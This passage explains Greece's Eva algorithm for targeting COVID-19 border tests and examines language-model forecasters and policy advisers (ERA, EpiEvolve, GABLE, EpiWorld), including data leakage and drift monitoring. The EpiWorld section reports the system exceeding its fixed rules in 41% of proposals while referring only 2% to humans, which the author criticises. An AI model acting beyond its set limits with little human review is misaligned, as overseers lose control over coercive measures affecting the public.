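Computer scientists call this a *bandit problem*, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler can *exploit* the machine that has paid best so far or *explore* one that might be better. Eva ranks groups by an index, which is the estimated rate plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is larger when the true rate could be much higher than the estimate. Suppose the bonus is 0.3 percentage points for A and 1.6 for B (invented figures). B's index is then 2.4% and A's is 2.3%, so the first test goes to B. Each test assigned to B reduces the uncertainty about its rate, which shrinks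 its bonus. After about 20 tests, B's index has dropped to 2.3%, and nearly all the remaining 80 go to A.

If B's rate really is 0.8%, moving 20 tests from A to B means missing one infected traveller about every four days. If B's rate has jumped to 8%, the 20 tests have an 81% chance of finding at least one case on the first day. Two positives would raise B's estimate from 0.8% to 2.1%, and its bonus would then move B to the top of the list. A hundred tests on B would then find about eight infected people a day, compared with two if they were used on A.

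These exploratory tests protected Eva against stale data, which had caused Google Flu Trends to fail. Eva discarded results after two weeks and kept assigning new tests, even to groups that looked safe. Some Greek officials at first considered such tests wasteful. Bastani and colleagues persuaded them with a dashboard that showed the range of uncertainty around each group's rate, since a group with a wide range might be dangerous even if it looked safe.

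Because laboratory results were delayed, a standard bandit algorithm would have kept sending tests to an uncertain group for up to two days, long after it had enough. Eva therefore counted each test as partly informative as soon as it assigned the test, by assuming that the result would match the current estimate. This left the estimated rate unchanged but reduced the uncertainty. In the data for 1 September, one country had an estimated 2.89 infections per 1,000 travellers and another had 0.54. The adjustment raised the share of arrivals tested from about 30% to nearly all for the first country, and lowered it from more than half to very few for the second.

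### How many more infections Eva found

The team published its evaluation in *Nature* in 2021. The table compares Eva with other policies using the same number of tests. Each figure is the number of infected travellers Eva found for every one the other policy would have found. Under the last three policies, a traveller's chance of being tested is proportional to a published figure for their country of origin.

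| Alternative policy | August–September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| By cases per head | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| By deaths per head | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| By share of tests positive | 1.25 | 1.14 |

Penn LDI, a health research institute at Bastani's university, reports that Eva found up to four times as many infections as random testing in the peak months. The fourfold figure must refer to the best days or weeks, because the average for those months was 1.85 times.

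The algorithm's advantage shrank in October, probably because there were fewer travellers. Arrivals at Crete's main airport fell from 249,104 in August to 103,619 in October, so the same laboratories could test a larger share of people, which makes the choice of whom to test less important.

Even in the peak months, most infected travellers entered Greece undetected. Testing one arrival in six at random would find about one infected traveller in six, and Eva found 1.85 times as many, or about 31%. Exemplars in Global Health's *Machine learning tool slowed the spread of COVID in Greece* gives a figure of about 40%, perhaps because it includes October. At a positive rate of 0.2%, 5,400 random tests a day would find about 11 infected people, and Eva would have found about 20.

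Nobody ran purely random testing alongside Eva, so these ratios are estimates. The standard method is *inverse propensity weighting*, which divides each positive result by the traveller's chance of being tested. Suppose 1,000 people arrive from each of two countries. Eva tests half of the first group and finds 10 infections, so there were probably about 20. It tests a tenth of the second group and finds one, which suggests 10. Random testing with the same 600 tests would cover 30% of all travellers and find about 9 of the estimated 30 infections, compared with Eva's 11.

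The calculation works only if every group gets some tests and staff pick people at random within each group. Eva's exploratory tests therefore also made it possible to evaluate the system. But each positive from a lightly tested group counts heavily, so one more infection in the second country would have put both policies at 12 and erased Eva's advantage. Over about 330,000 tests in two months, much of this noise should average out.

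A more lasting weakness is that the developers evaluated their own system against alternatives they had chosen. Their graphs also omit infection numbers and country names for privacy reasons, which makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

### Why published case rates were a poor guide

In 2020 many European governments based their border rules on each country's published cases or deaths. These figures mostly described people ill enough to seek a test, whereas people flying on holiday usually feel well. Countries also differed in whom they tested and how they counted deaths. A country that tested widely could look more dangerous than one that hardly tested.

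Public data were also late. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that Eva detected a rise in a country's infections a median of nine days earlier than machine-learning models using only public data. Bastani advised countries not to rely on public data alone, and said that a country unable to test at its own border should copy the rules of one that can.

Accounts differ on whether Eva used public data. Knowledge Bridges, a Greek site, reports that Eva combined public data with border test results, but the formulas in the design paper use only the test results.

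### Who decided to require tests before travel

Greece also used Eva's estimates to help decide which countries to "grey-list", a stricter measure that let their travellers enter only with a negative laboratory test from the previous 72 hours. This affected everyone on a flight, including people whom Eva would never have selected for testing.

- *28 July.* Greece requires tests from passengers on flights from Bulgaria and Romania. The notice from the Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Announcement regarding flights from Bulgaria and Romania to Greece* (2020) exempts Greek citizens, permanent residents and people on essential business.
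- *12 August.* The rule extends to Malta. A health ministry committee on infectious diseases had suggested it, and Nikos Hardalias, the head of civil protection, announced it, according to The Malta Independent (2020).
- *17 August.* Sweden, Belgium, the Netherlands, Spain and the Czech Republic join the list on the recommendation of epidemiologists, as Keep Talking Greece (2020) reports.
- *28 August.* Hardalias takes the Netherlands off the list because its data have improved, and bans flights from Catalonia from the end of the month (GTP's *Greece Stops Flights from Barcelona* (2020)).
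- *Mid-September.* Travellers from Sweden now face only sample testing on arrival (GTP's *Covid-19 Travel Guidelines for Entry to Greece Updated* (2020)).

Ministers and their advisers made these decisions by combining Eva's estimates with their own considerations. Bastani and colleagues call grey-listing "diplomatically sensitive". There was no fixed threshold at which an estimate triggered a rule, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the algorithm contributed to any one listing. The first listing came before the final version of Eva was running.

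Listing countries early was the more coercive measure, and it brought a modest gain. The team estimated that it stopped 6.7% more infected travellers in the peak season, according to Nature Asia, the publisher's press service.

Grey-listing a country also changed its border test results. Once travellers from Spain need a negative test to board, fewer infected people arrive, and the border results make Spain look safer than it is. An official who lifted the rule because of those results could let more infected travellers in again. The team's estimates partly accounted for countries' different risk levels, but officials can't tell from a low rate among people who have already tested negative how many infected people would arrive without the requirement.

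### Whether Greece had fewer infections because of Eva

Finding more infected travellers should reduce the spread of the virus, but the studies of Greece that summer can't show by how much. Kostaki, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Molecular Epidemiology of SARS-CoV-2 in Greece*, sequenced virus samples, traced their origins and estimated that 41% of infections were imported in March 2020, 11.5% from April to June under strict travel limits, and 8.8% from July to September after the borders reopened. They credit border screening and public health measures for the low summer figure.

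A low imported share can still mean many imported cases if local cases are rising too. The health authorities classed 15.5% of 1,873 cases as imported in the second period and 13.8% of 15,869 in the third, so imported cases rose from about 290 to almost 2,200. Some of the increase came from wider testing. The summer sample had only 132 sequences, and nearly all of the study's samples came from the Athens region rather than from tourist resorts.

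In *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic*, Bogogiannidou, Koureas and colleagues (2023) tested leftover blood samples for antibodies from Crete, which received about two million travellers that season. By December, 2.6% of people there had been infected, compared with 10.8% on the mainland. But the two figures were almost the same in September and October, and the gap opened only after the tourists had gone home, so it is weak evidence about border testing. Bogogiannidou and colleagues acknowledge that other studies found lasting effects of travel on infections.

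Members of the Eva team co-wrote both studies, and neither study compares Greece with a similar country that tested travellers at random. Greece went back into lockdown in November, within days of Eva's last tests.

### Nationality, privacy and consent

Eva's selection of travellers for testing depended on where they came from, so a careful traveller from a country with many infections was far more likely to be swabbed, and then advised to isolate until the result arrived, than a careless one from a country with few. Only 2 to 5 in 1,000 tests at the border were positive.

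Bastani told WBUR that relying on measured outcomes could reduce bias, because officials may consider some nationalities risky without evidence. Eva's design partly supports this. It used the share of tests that were positive, so testing one nationality more often did not by itself make it look more infected. But estimates for travellers from rarely seen countries were based mostly on other travellers' results, and some people had to take a test mainly because Eva had little data on people like them. The government, not the algorithm, exempted Greek citizens in July, and that is harder to defend on health grounds. A Greek returning from Bucharest could have caught the virus there as easily as a Romanian.

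European data protection law limited the developers to anonymised data with few personal details. Bastani suggested that countries with looser rules could add occupation. Eva's record is an argument for collecting less. The program never split a group by age or gender all summer, so those two questions on the form did not improve the targeting.

In *What if AI-powered passenger locator forms could help stop the spread*, a European Parliament briefing published after Eva's season had ended, Kritikos (2020) questioned whether travellers could give informed consent to a form they had to complete. Kritikos also warned that errors could stigmatise people suspected of infection and called for assessments of such algorithms' effects.

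### Problems without a random test

Eva had unusually favourable conditions. A laboratory could find out within two days whether each person tested was infected, and a wasted test cost little. Officials also had a list of everyone who was about to arrive. Exemplars in Global Health notes that the system would bring little benefit to a country that can test everybody, or to one without a central database of arrivals and results.

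Most emergency decisions lack these conditions. A government can't lock down randomly chosen cities every morning to find out which ones need it. The effects would take weeks to appear, people would travel between the cities, and a lockdown would burden people much more than a swab does. The government can still explore by testing a random sample of households for infection, including households in districts that look safe. Such a survey would show where the virus is spreading, but the government would still need a scenario projection to estimate the effect of closing a city.

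## Language models as epidemic forecasters and policy advisers

Researchers have begun to use language models to make epidemic projections, and even to propose public health measures. A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text, like the one behind ChatGPT. It can process policy announcements and news of a variant as well as numbers. Four recent systems use language models differently. Google's ERA uses one to write forecasting software, EpiEvolve to forecast hospital trends directly, GABLE to simulate how people change their behaviour, and EpiWorld to propose public health measures.

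Only Google's system has forecast epidemics as they happened. Researchers have tested the other three on past or simulated epidemics, and a language model's training data may have included accounts of the past ones.

### Google's search through 2,000 programs

ERA, short for Empirical Research Assistance, never asks the language model how many people will go to hospital. It asks for a program that can forecast the number. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* describes the procedure for COVID-19:

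1. *Writing.* The language model receives a description of the task, the data and the scoring rule, which is the weighted interval score (WIS). It writes a program.
2. *Scoring.* ERA runs the program and scores its forecasts for the previous six weeks.
3. *Choosing.* ERA picks one of the programs written so far and asks the language model to improve it. It prefers programs with good scores but gives a bonus to those it has rarely built on. Greece's Eva balanced exploiting and exploring in much the same way.
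4. *Forecasting.* After 2,000 programs, ERA uses the best one to forecast the weeks that follow.

ERA then moves the six-week window forward and searches again. Because of this *rolling validation*, it never chooses a program using the outcomes that the program will forecast. It also avoids one failure of Google Flu Trends, whose engineers left the same model in place for years. But the best of 2,000 programs on six weeks of data may have scored well by chance, as happened when Google Flu Trends picked 45 queries out of 50 million. If admissions fell throughout those six weeks, the scores are also a poor predictor of how well a program will forecast the next wave.

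The paper's claim that 14 AI-written models beat the official ensemble comes from a separate, smaller test. Most of the 14 were hybrids of two existing teams' methods. The test covered only three forecast dates, all in April 2025, so it shows little about how the hybrids would perform over a whole winter.

### Corrections that the human teams never saw

Google's main test covered the 2024–25 season after it had ended. ERA's average WIS was 25.9, 11% better than the ensemble's 29.1. But the researchers gave ERA the hospital figures as they stood on 1 May 2025, including every correction made since the winter, while the teams in the ensemble had only the figures available each week.

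Suppose a state first reports 80 admissions for a week and later corrects this to 120, and the next week has 125. A team that forecast "same as last week" at the time would have predicted 80 and been wrong by 45, while the same rule applied later to the corrected figures would predict 120 and be wrong by only 5.

Google announced the study's publication in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, in a post by Dorfman and Brenner (2026), *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*. Three months later, in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) sorted ERA's forecasts by how much the most recent figure was later revised. A ratio below 1 means ERA did better than the ensemble.

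| Later change in the latest figure | Share of forecasts | ERA's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

ERA and the ensemble performed equally well where the figures had hardly changed. Nine of the 1,430 cases accounted for a fifth of ERA's total advantage, and in those nine the ensemble had started from badly wrong numbers. Bracher and Funk conclude that the leaked corrections explain nearly all of ERA's advantage.

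The critics are probably right about the largest gains. The table doesn't quite prove the rest, because weeks with big corrections, such as those around Christmas, may also be harder to forecast. A better program would gain most in those weeks too. Rerunning ERA on the figures available at the time would settle the question. Even if the critics are right, software written by an AI matched the combined work of the expert teams, though still with the help of corrected data.

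The live 2025–26 season was a better test because forecasters couldn't use corrections that hadn't been made yet. Google entered a revised system that combines several AI-written programs instead of picking one. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that the system consistently matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), another common winter infection. Bracher and Funk accept this result.

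Nicholas Reich, a consultant to the project, runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19, according to Google Research (2026). This overlap is less of a concern because Google submitted its forecasts before the outcomes were known. One season is still a short record, and Bracher and Funk warn that models' relative performance can change markedly over time.

ERA mainly helps where specialists are scarce, since it can produce a model for a new disease or a small region without a team of them. Turning points are still hard to predict. The programs in the 2024–25 test used only past admissions and population sizes, so they could not have detected a new variant before it raised admissions.

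### A forecaster that keeps notes on its mistakes

PandemicLLM, from 2025, gives the language model that kind of information. It combines hospital figures with vaccination rates, genetic data and the text of public health policies. Lauren Gardner of Johns Hopkins University, one of its developers, told BioTechniques (*AI tool for forecasting infectious disease risk*) that a pressing challenge was working out what drives surges and building that into the models. For each US state, PandemicLLM predicts one of five trends in hospitalisations, from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase.

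Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *EpiEvolve*, trained a model of this type on data up to May 2021, then left it unchanged for the next 81 weeks. It chose the right trend for 71% of states and weeks during the first Omicron wave, but for only 43% after the BA.5 variant arrived in mid-2022. Their own system, EpiEvolve, uses the same unchanged model but gives it a growing file of notes:

- When a week's outcomes arrive, the language model writes one sentence about each forecast, explaining which clue supported it or should have changed it.
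- Every four weeks, the system turns recurring mistakes into rules and records how often each rule has been right.
- Before each new forecast, it looks up the eight most similar past cases. Cases from an earlier variant's period count half as much.

In the week of 13 June 2022, for example, Florida's hospitalisations had been stable in four of the last five weeks, and without notes the model predicted that they would stay stable. The notes included a rise in neighbouring Georgia a week earlier, as BA.5 spread there. They also included a rule that hospitalisations usually increase moderately when a variant is emerging, the last two or more weeks have been stable and the vaccination rate is below 75%. That rule had been right 71% of the time. With the notes, the model correctly predicted a moderate increase.

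| Forecaster | Accuracy, all 81 weeks | During BA.2 | During BA.5 | Weeks to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast Hub ensemble, converted | 32.5% | 46.9% | 13.9% | No figure |
| PandemicLLM, unchanged | 56.1% | 64.2% | 43.1% | 5 |
| PandemicLLM, regularly retrained | 56.6% | 62.5% | 46.0% | 5 |
| EpiEvolve | 62.9% | 68.7% | 56.3% | 2 |

The comparison with unchanged PandemicLLM is fair, since both use the same model and data. The comparison with the ensemble is much weaker because the Hub's teams forecast numbers of admissions, which Lu and colleagues then converted into the five trends. During BA.5 the converted ensemble was right less often than random guessing, which would score 20%. This suggests the conversion caused part of the poor result. The main comparison also lacks a simple baseline such as "same trend as last week".

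Lu and colleagues define recovery narrowly, as the number of weeks until a forecaster first reaches its own later average accuracy under the new variant, which can be low. EpiEvolve recovered quickly by this measure, but its accuracy fell from 69% under BA.2 to 56% under BA.5. The ensemble has no recovery time because its accuracy fell by more than half and stayed low.

EpiEvolve can take in news of a new variant, which most of the German models could not do when Alpha arrived, but late data remain a problem. Its test assumed that each week's outcomes were known before the next forecast. When Saxony's overwhelmed hospitals stopped reporting promptly, a system like this would have received falling numbers, treated its correct prediction of an increase as an error, and adjusted in the wrong direction. A hospital manager would also need to know how many patients to expect, which a trend alone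 doesn't provide.

Language models have done less well when asked to forecast the figure directly. In *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, Makkuni and Joshi (2026) gave a language model the last eight weekly figures for each of 60 Pennsylvania counties and asked for the next. Its answers followed the broad trends but did not consistently beat simple statistical baselines, including one that repeated last week's figure. That baseline was unusually strong because each figure was a 14-day average, so it shared seven days with the one before. The language model was more useful when it predicted other quantities, such as ventilator use and searches about loss of smell, and a conventional statistical model used those predictions to make the forecast.

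### Simulated contacts in France

Models that assume unchanged behaviour overestimate an epidemic when people become cautious. Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, tried to correct this with GABLE, which they tested on France's second COVID-19 wave in autumn 2020. GABLE starts from diaries in which French people had listed everyone they met on an ordinary day before the pandemic. Each week it works in three steps:

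1. The language model reads a person's age and diary, the restrictions in force and the state of the epidemic. For each contact in the diary, it decides whether the person would still meet them.
2. GABLE adds up the remaining contacts by age group and enters them into a conventional simulation of transmission.
3. The simulation projects next week's hospital admissions, and the language model uses these to decide about the following week's contacts.

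The simulated people reacted plausibly to the first lockdown. The average was 12.7 contacts a day before the pandemic and fell to between 3.2 and 3.7 in simulations using three language models. An estimate from mobility data gave 3.4. Nobody could check these numbers against contacts measured directly over the same period.

GABLE's forecasts for one to four weeks ahead had an average weighted interval score (WIS) of 1,298, where lower is better. The same simulation scored 2,443 when it used contacts estimated from mobility data, and three standard statistical methods scored between 3,047 and 4,148. One week ahead, GABLE only matched the best statistical method, so its advantage came in forecasts further ahead, when behaviour has time to change. Its 95% intervals contained 96% of the outcomes.

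The mobility version had to keep contacts at their level on the day of the forecast. Some of GABLE's advantage may therefore come from letting behaviour respond at all, and a simple formula in which contacts fall as admissions rise might have achieved part of it. The test also covered only 13 starting weeks in one wave, and the four-week forecasts overlapped.

The largest errors came in two October forecasts that extended into the second lockdown. GABLE held restrictions constant, so its simulated people kept meeting while real people stayed at home. In forecasts during which the rules tightened, it projected 50% more contacts by the fourth week than its own later reconstruction. GABLE can estimate how the public will respond to a government's rules, but it cannot predict what those rules will be.

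When Mao and colleagues gave GABLE the restrictions that France would actually adopt, its average error was 2.8% after one week and 21.7% after four. They then used it to project that keeping the late-October rules instead of locking down would have led to 46% more hospital admissions over four weeks. British ministers lacked this kind of estimate in 2020, when their modellers and behavioural scientists worked separately. But no later data can confirm the projection, because France did not follow that policy.

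### EpiWorld and the choice of measures

*EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also recommends what a government should do. It combines a language model with a "world model", a neural network trained to predict how hospitalisations, cases and deaths respond to public health measures. Fixed rules based on public health guidance set the strongest measure that would be proportionate in each state each week. The language model is given these rules and some standard statistics, such as the current reproduction number, and proposes measures with written reasons. The world model then projects their effects. After a series of simulated epidemics, the system records lessons and uses them to adjust its statistics in later runs.

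The recommendations can only be as good as the world model's predictions, so Memon and colleagues compared the model with other forecasters on conditions like those in the training data and on unfamiliar ones. The table gives the error in predicted peak size on a logarithmic scale, where 0.1 means an error of roughly 10% and 1.1 means the prediction was off by a factor of about three.

| Forecaster | Simulated COVID-19, familiar | Simulated COVID-19, unfamiliar | Real US data, familiar | Real US data, unfamiliar |
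|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmental-GP | 0.062 | 0.558 | 0.332 | 1.102 |
| PAN-cODE | 0.105 | 0.462 | 0.553 | 0.912 |
| EARTH | 0.067 | 0.226 | 0.356 | 0.468 |
| epidemia, pretrained | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.430 | 0.310 |
| EpiWorld | 0.063 | 0.210 | 0.339 | 0.414 |

Compartmental-GP was the most accurate on familiar conditions but the least accurate of these five on unfamiliar ones. On the simulated data, its error rose ninefold. Anyone who chose a forecaster by its past record would have picked the wrong one for an emergency. EpiWorld's error also more than tripled on the simulated data. Memon and colleagues write that EpiWorld had the smallest peak error on unfamiliar conditions in every dataset, but in their table epidemia, an older statistical model, had a smaller one on the real American data.

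The world model estimates that EpiWorld's measures would have reduced American hospitalisations by 59% over eight weeks compared with the measures that states actually took, and that the best competing method would have reduced them by 37.5%. The model's 95% intervals contained the outcomes only about 68% of the time. For the simulated COVID-19 epidemic, Memon and colleagues repeated the test in the separate simulator that had generated the data, and EpiWorld kept its advantage, but no such check is possible for the real United States.

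In one example, from Ohio's Delta wave, EpiWorld proposed masks, testing, contact tracing and protection for vulnerable people, without broad closures. It projected that these measures would lower the peak by 1.68 hospitalisations per 100,000 people. The world model's average error in reproducing Ohio's actual epidemic was almost as large, at 1.56. Some of that error may cancel out when the same model projects both policies, but a governor could hardly rely on a projected benefit of that size.

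Lessons from one epidemic can also be wrong for the next. EpiWorld learned from Omicron that stricter measures achieve little. When Memon and colleagues applied the Omicron lessons to a simulated first wave, in a population without immunity, the system reacted too weakly and the outcome was 12.1% worse. They now build a separate set of lessons for each type of epidemic, but officials may not know which type they are facing in the first weeks of a new disease.

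EpiWorld made 2,640 proposals for American states, and 41% went beyond its fixed rules, which never allowed a full stay-at-home order. In nearly all of these cases, the language model kept masks and testing in place while a wave was declining. Memon and colleagues regard this as almost no burden, and their system refers only the other cases, 2% of all proposals, to a human for approval. But a legal requirement to wear a mask is coercive, so a tendency to prolong one deserves human review too. The system's main score wouldn't reveal the problem, because it counts hospitalisations and not the harm done by restrictions. Report 9 also left out these harms, but it told readers so.

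### Government use so far

Software written by a language model already contributes to an official American flu forecast. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists the software, Google's model, among the contributors, and the forecasts published at the end of May still included it (CDC, 2026). It is one of several dozen models, so its influence on the combined forecast is small.

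No government is known to have used EpiEvolve, GABLE or EpiWorld to decide on restrictions. Memon and colleagues present EpiWorld as an aid for officials, who would still make the final decisions, and write that using it in practice would require dedicated validation studies and continuous human oversight. That oversight might be less effective than expected, because EpiWorld's proposals come with fluent reasons and AI can be very persuasive.

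### Knowledge of past epidemics

A language model trained in 2024 or 2025 probably learned from a great deal of text about COVID-19. If researchers ask it to forecast the autumn of 2020, its answer may partly draw on text about what happened. This leak is harder to prevent than the one in Google's test, because researchers can reload the hospital figures as they stood on a given day, but they can't remove a trained model's information about how the pandemic went.

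EpiEvolve's weekly procedure keeps future outcomes out of its notes, but its language model, Qwen3, came out in 2025 and may have been trained on text describing those outcomes. Its input also names variants such as BA.5, which could help the model draw on that text. This could inflate the accuracy of both EpiEvolve and unchanged PandemicLLM, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. Memon and colleagues point out that EpiWorld's advice for Ohio broadly agrees with later studies of the Delta wave. That agreement would be better evidence if the language model could not have been trained on those studies.

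Mao and colleagues took the problem more seriously, removing the dates and calling COVID-19 a "febrile respiratory infectious disease". In further tests they removed more clues, or told the language model which epidemic it was dealing with, and the results hardly changed. GABLE may not have relied on its memory, or the language model may have recognised the pandemic even without the name, as most people would if they read about a respiratory disease that had closed a country's schools and shops. Mao and colleagues accept that their tests can't rule out the second possibility and that GABLE needs testing in a new epidemic.

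### Different answers to the same question

Language models can give different answers to the same question, whereas a conventional model gives the same forecast from the same data and random seed. Makkuni and Joshi therefore ran each forecast three times. Lu and colleagues warn that EpiEvolve may be sensitive to the wording of its instructions. Its accuracy also fell from 62.9% to 61.2% when it looked up four past cases instead of eight, cutting its lead over PandemicLLM by a quarter.

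The choice of language model can determine whether a simulated epidemic grows or shrinks. For France's second lockdown, estimates of average daily contacts ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across Mao and colleagues' three language models. Transmission in the simulation is proportional to contacts, so if the lower figure meant that each case infected 0.8 others, the higher one would mean almost 1.2. GABLE corrects the overall level by fitting it to recent hospital admissions, but it can't do this for a restriction that no one has tried yet.

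In EpiWorld's simulated epidemic, GPT-5's measures led to twice as many hospitalisations as those of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Hospitalisations alone don't show which model was the better adviser, because the smaller model's measures may have been more burdensome.

An official could ask several language models the same question in several wordings and compare the answers. Wide disagreement would be a good reason for distrust, but the official could not treat a narrow range as a prediction interval, because all the models may have been trained on the same accounts of the last pandemic and predict that the next one will resemble it.

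### Missing inputs that nobody mentions

Suppose five regions each send a file reporting 200 hospital admissions. The national total is 1,000, up 11% from 900 last week. If one file fails to load and the AI adviser adds up the other four, it gets 800 and reports an 11% fall. An official who doesn't know the file is missing might lift restrictions as a result.

Gaps in the data can also disappear before the AI starts work. In the 2024–25 test, Google's researchers replaced missing hospital figures with zeros so that the AI-written programs would run. They disclosed this in their paper, but a zero in the programs' input could mean either that a state had no patients or that it sent no report. An AI adviser should warn officials about gaps, as the organisers of the German nowcasts did about Saxony, but a government shouldn't depend on that. A few lines of ordinary code could count the files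 before the language model starts and print the number missing next to its answer.

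## How to notice that the data have changed

A change in what the data mean is harder to notice than a missing file. For instance, people with flu may start typing different words into Google while the search data remain complete. In the earlier cases, people took from a few days to a year and a half to notice and respond.

| Case | What changed | Time until a correction, warning or withdrawal | What revealed it |
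|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends, spring 2009 | What people with flu searched for | About five months | Doctor visits reported to the CDC |
| Google Flu Trends, from August 2011 | Possibly the search engine's suggestions, possibly searches by healthy people | About a year and a half | Doctor visits reported to the CDC |
| American case counts | Who took a test, and why | No single date | Hospital admissions and deaths |
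| American case forecasts, from November 2020 | Human behaviour and, later, the variant | Ten months | Reported cases |
| Saxony's hospital nowcasts, November 2021 | The reporting delay | Noticed at the time | The organisers' knowledge that reporting had broken down |
| The CDC's estimate of Omicron's share, December 2021 | Probably the order in which laboratories sequenced samples | Eight days | Later sequences from the same week |
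| Australian case forecasts, June 2022 | The variant | By the next round of forecasts | Genetic data from one state |

In the cases with the longest delays, data were available to check the predictions, but no rule required anyone to act when the predictions did badly. The CDC published its flu figures every week while Google's estimates were too high, and anyone could compare the American case forecasts with the reported cases.

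### Errors that keep the same sign

The cheapest defence is to record each week whether the estimate was too high or too low. Google's flu estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. If high and low weeks were equally likely and independent, like coin tosses, the chance of 100 or more high weeks would be

$$\frac{1}{2^{108}} \sum_{k=100}^{108} \binom{108}{k} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-21}$$

or about one in 850 billion billion. That exaggerates the evidence, because a model that is too high this week will probably be too high next week as well, even if it is right on average. Suppose each error has a 90% chance of having the same sign as the one before. The chance of 100 or more high weeks is then about one in 1,900. With a 95% chance it is about one in 70. The 108 weeks also start where the run of overestimates starts, which makes them look more unusual than weeks chosen in advance. The run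 is still good evidence of a fault, but much weaker than the coin-toss figure suggests.

An alarm based on runs of high errors also takes longer to detect a problem when errors persist from week to week. If errors are independent, the chance of eight high weeks in a row is one in 256. If each week's error has a 90% chance of being in the same direction as the last, that chance rises to 24%, and a run must last 47 weeks to be as unlikely as eight weeks of independent errors. An alarm should therefore also consider the relative size of the errors, which could have exposed the fault in Google's model a year before its famous failure.

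EpiEvolve, Lu and colleagues' language-model forecaster that keeps notes on its mistakes, has an alarm that goes off when the average error across all states is more than two standard deviations above its earlier level. If the errors follow a bell curve, this should produce one false alarm in about 44 weeks. The alarm went off three times in 81 weeks. A separate alarm, for a new dominant variant, went off four times. Without either alarm, EpiEvolve still recovered from a new variant, but it took three weeks instead of two, and its accuracy fell from 62.9% to 61.2%.

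### Inputs that no longer look familiar

A model's operators can also compare its newest inputs with the data it was built on. They can do this on the day the reports arrive, without waiting to learn whether the model's estimates were right. Suppose 5% of the patients in the original data were over 80, and 60 of this week's 400 patients are. The operators would expect about 20, with a standard deviation of 4.4, so 60 is far outside the normal range.

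The test's main drawback is false alarms. If the operators test 200 inputs every week and investigate any result that would occur by chance less than once in 100 tests, they will investigate about two a week even when nothing has changed. The test also fails when the inputs look normal but their relation to the disease has changed, as it did in Germany when the milder Omicron variant replaced Delta.

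Operators should also monitor how the data are produced, including the number of tests, the number of laboratories reporting and the age of the samples. A log of changes to Google's search engine would have helped the company's flu engineers, but it would have been long, since Google announced 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone.

### A simple baseline running alongside

Errors can grow because the epidemic has become harder to forecast, even if nothing is wrong with the model. Comparing the model with a baseline such as "same as last week" helps to show whether the epidemic or the model is responsible. If the model's average error rises from 10 to 20 while the baseline's rises from 15 to 30, the week was probably harder to forecast. If the baseline's error stays at 15 while the model's rises, there is a problem with the model.

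Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who ran the American COVID-19 Forecast Hub, compared its forecasts with a baseline after 18 months. The Hub's death forecasts beat the baseline nearly every week. Its case and hospitalisation forecasts beat it on average but did worse in several weeks of the Delta wave, especially at longer horizons.

The baseline takes very little effort to run, but it is a low standard in calm periods. Castle points out that copying last week's random error doubles the variance of the forecast errors. A model can therefore beat the baseline for years just by smoothing out noise, which is little evidence of how it will perform when the epidemic changes.

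### A random sample as an anchor

Baselines and error checks depend on official figures, which can also drift. A survey that tests randomly chosen people does not depend on who seeks a test. Britain's Office for National Statistics ran one from 2020 to 2023, regularly testing members of randomly selected households whether or not they felt ill.

Suppose a city has a million people, its survey finds that 2% are infected, and its laboratories have reported 5,000 of these 20,000 infections. A month later the laboratories report only 3,000, but the survey still finds 2%. There are still 20,000 infections, and the laboratories are now finding 15% of them instead of 25%. A nowcast based on laboratory reports alone would have shown a 40% drop in infections.

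The survey has to be large. With 10,000 participants and 2% infected, the 95% range is about 1.7% to 2.3%. For a district with 1,000 of those participants, the range is 1.1% to 2.9%. Testing several people per household widens both ranges, because household members infect each other. Early in an epidemic, when one person in 10,000 is infected, the whole survey would find one case on average, with a 37% chance of finding none. A random survey is therefore a good check on other data during a large epidemic, but a poor way to discover a new one. It also has to start before the data change, because a survey that starts today can't measure last month's infections.

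### Recalibration on a schedule

Operators should refit a model, or correct its output, on a fixed schedule, because nobody has a reason to check a model that seems to work. Google skipped its planned yearly updates because its model seemed to be working.

Refitting can also make a model worse. A model refitted to incomplete reports will fit the reporting delay as if it were a fall in disease. Google's 2009 refit may have made its estimates more sensitive to news coverage. Keeping the old version running for a while after each refit is safer. If the two versions disagree, the refit is the cause, but if both start to fail at once, something has probably changed in the data.

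### A withdrawal rule fixed in advance

Some forecasts can't be repaired in time, and their publisher has to decide when to stop issuing them. The Forecast Hub's case forecasts failed badly in November 2020, but the Hub kept publishing case forecasts up to four weeks ahead until 6 September 2021, when it dropped the three- and four-week forecasts from its official ensemble. By 27 September it had also dropped the two-week case forecasts and all hospitalisation forecasts beyond 14 days.

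Reich and colleagues acknowledge that they had set no criteria beforehand. After seeing the results, they settled on an informal rule that a publishable forecast should never have more than three consecutive weeks in which its 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes. Nearly all the suspended forecasts had broken this rule.

The rule is simple and public, but slow. The outcome of a four-week-ahead forecast is known four weeks after publication, and the rule requires four bad weeks in a row, so the Hub would withdraw the forecast seven weeks after issuing the first bad one. By then the wave may have passed its peak, so the rule would mostly protect officials in the next wave.

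Resuming a suspended forecast also requires a rule. When the CDC stopped summarising case forecasts, a notice from the U.S. Department of Health & Human Services made their return conditional on "sustained improvements in performance", without defining how long these had to last. Reich and colleagues were more specific, wanting evidence from both the rise and the fall of another wave, because longer-range forecasts can look accurate for months and then fail.

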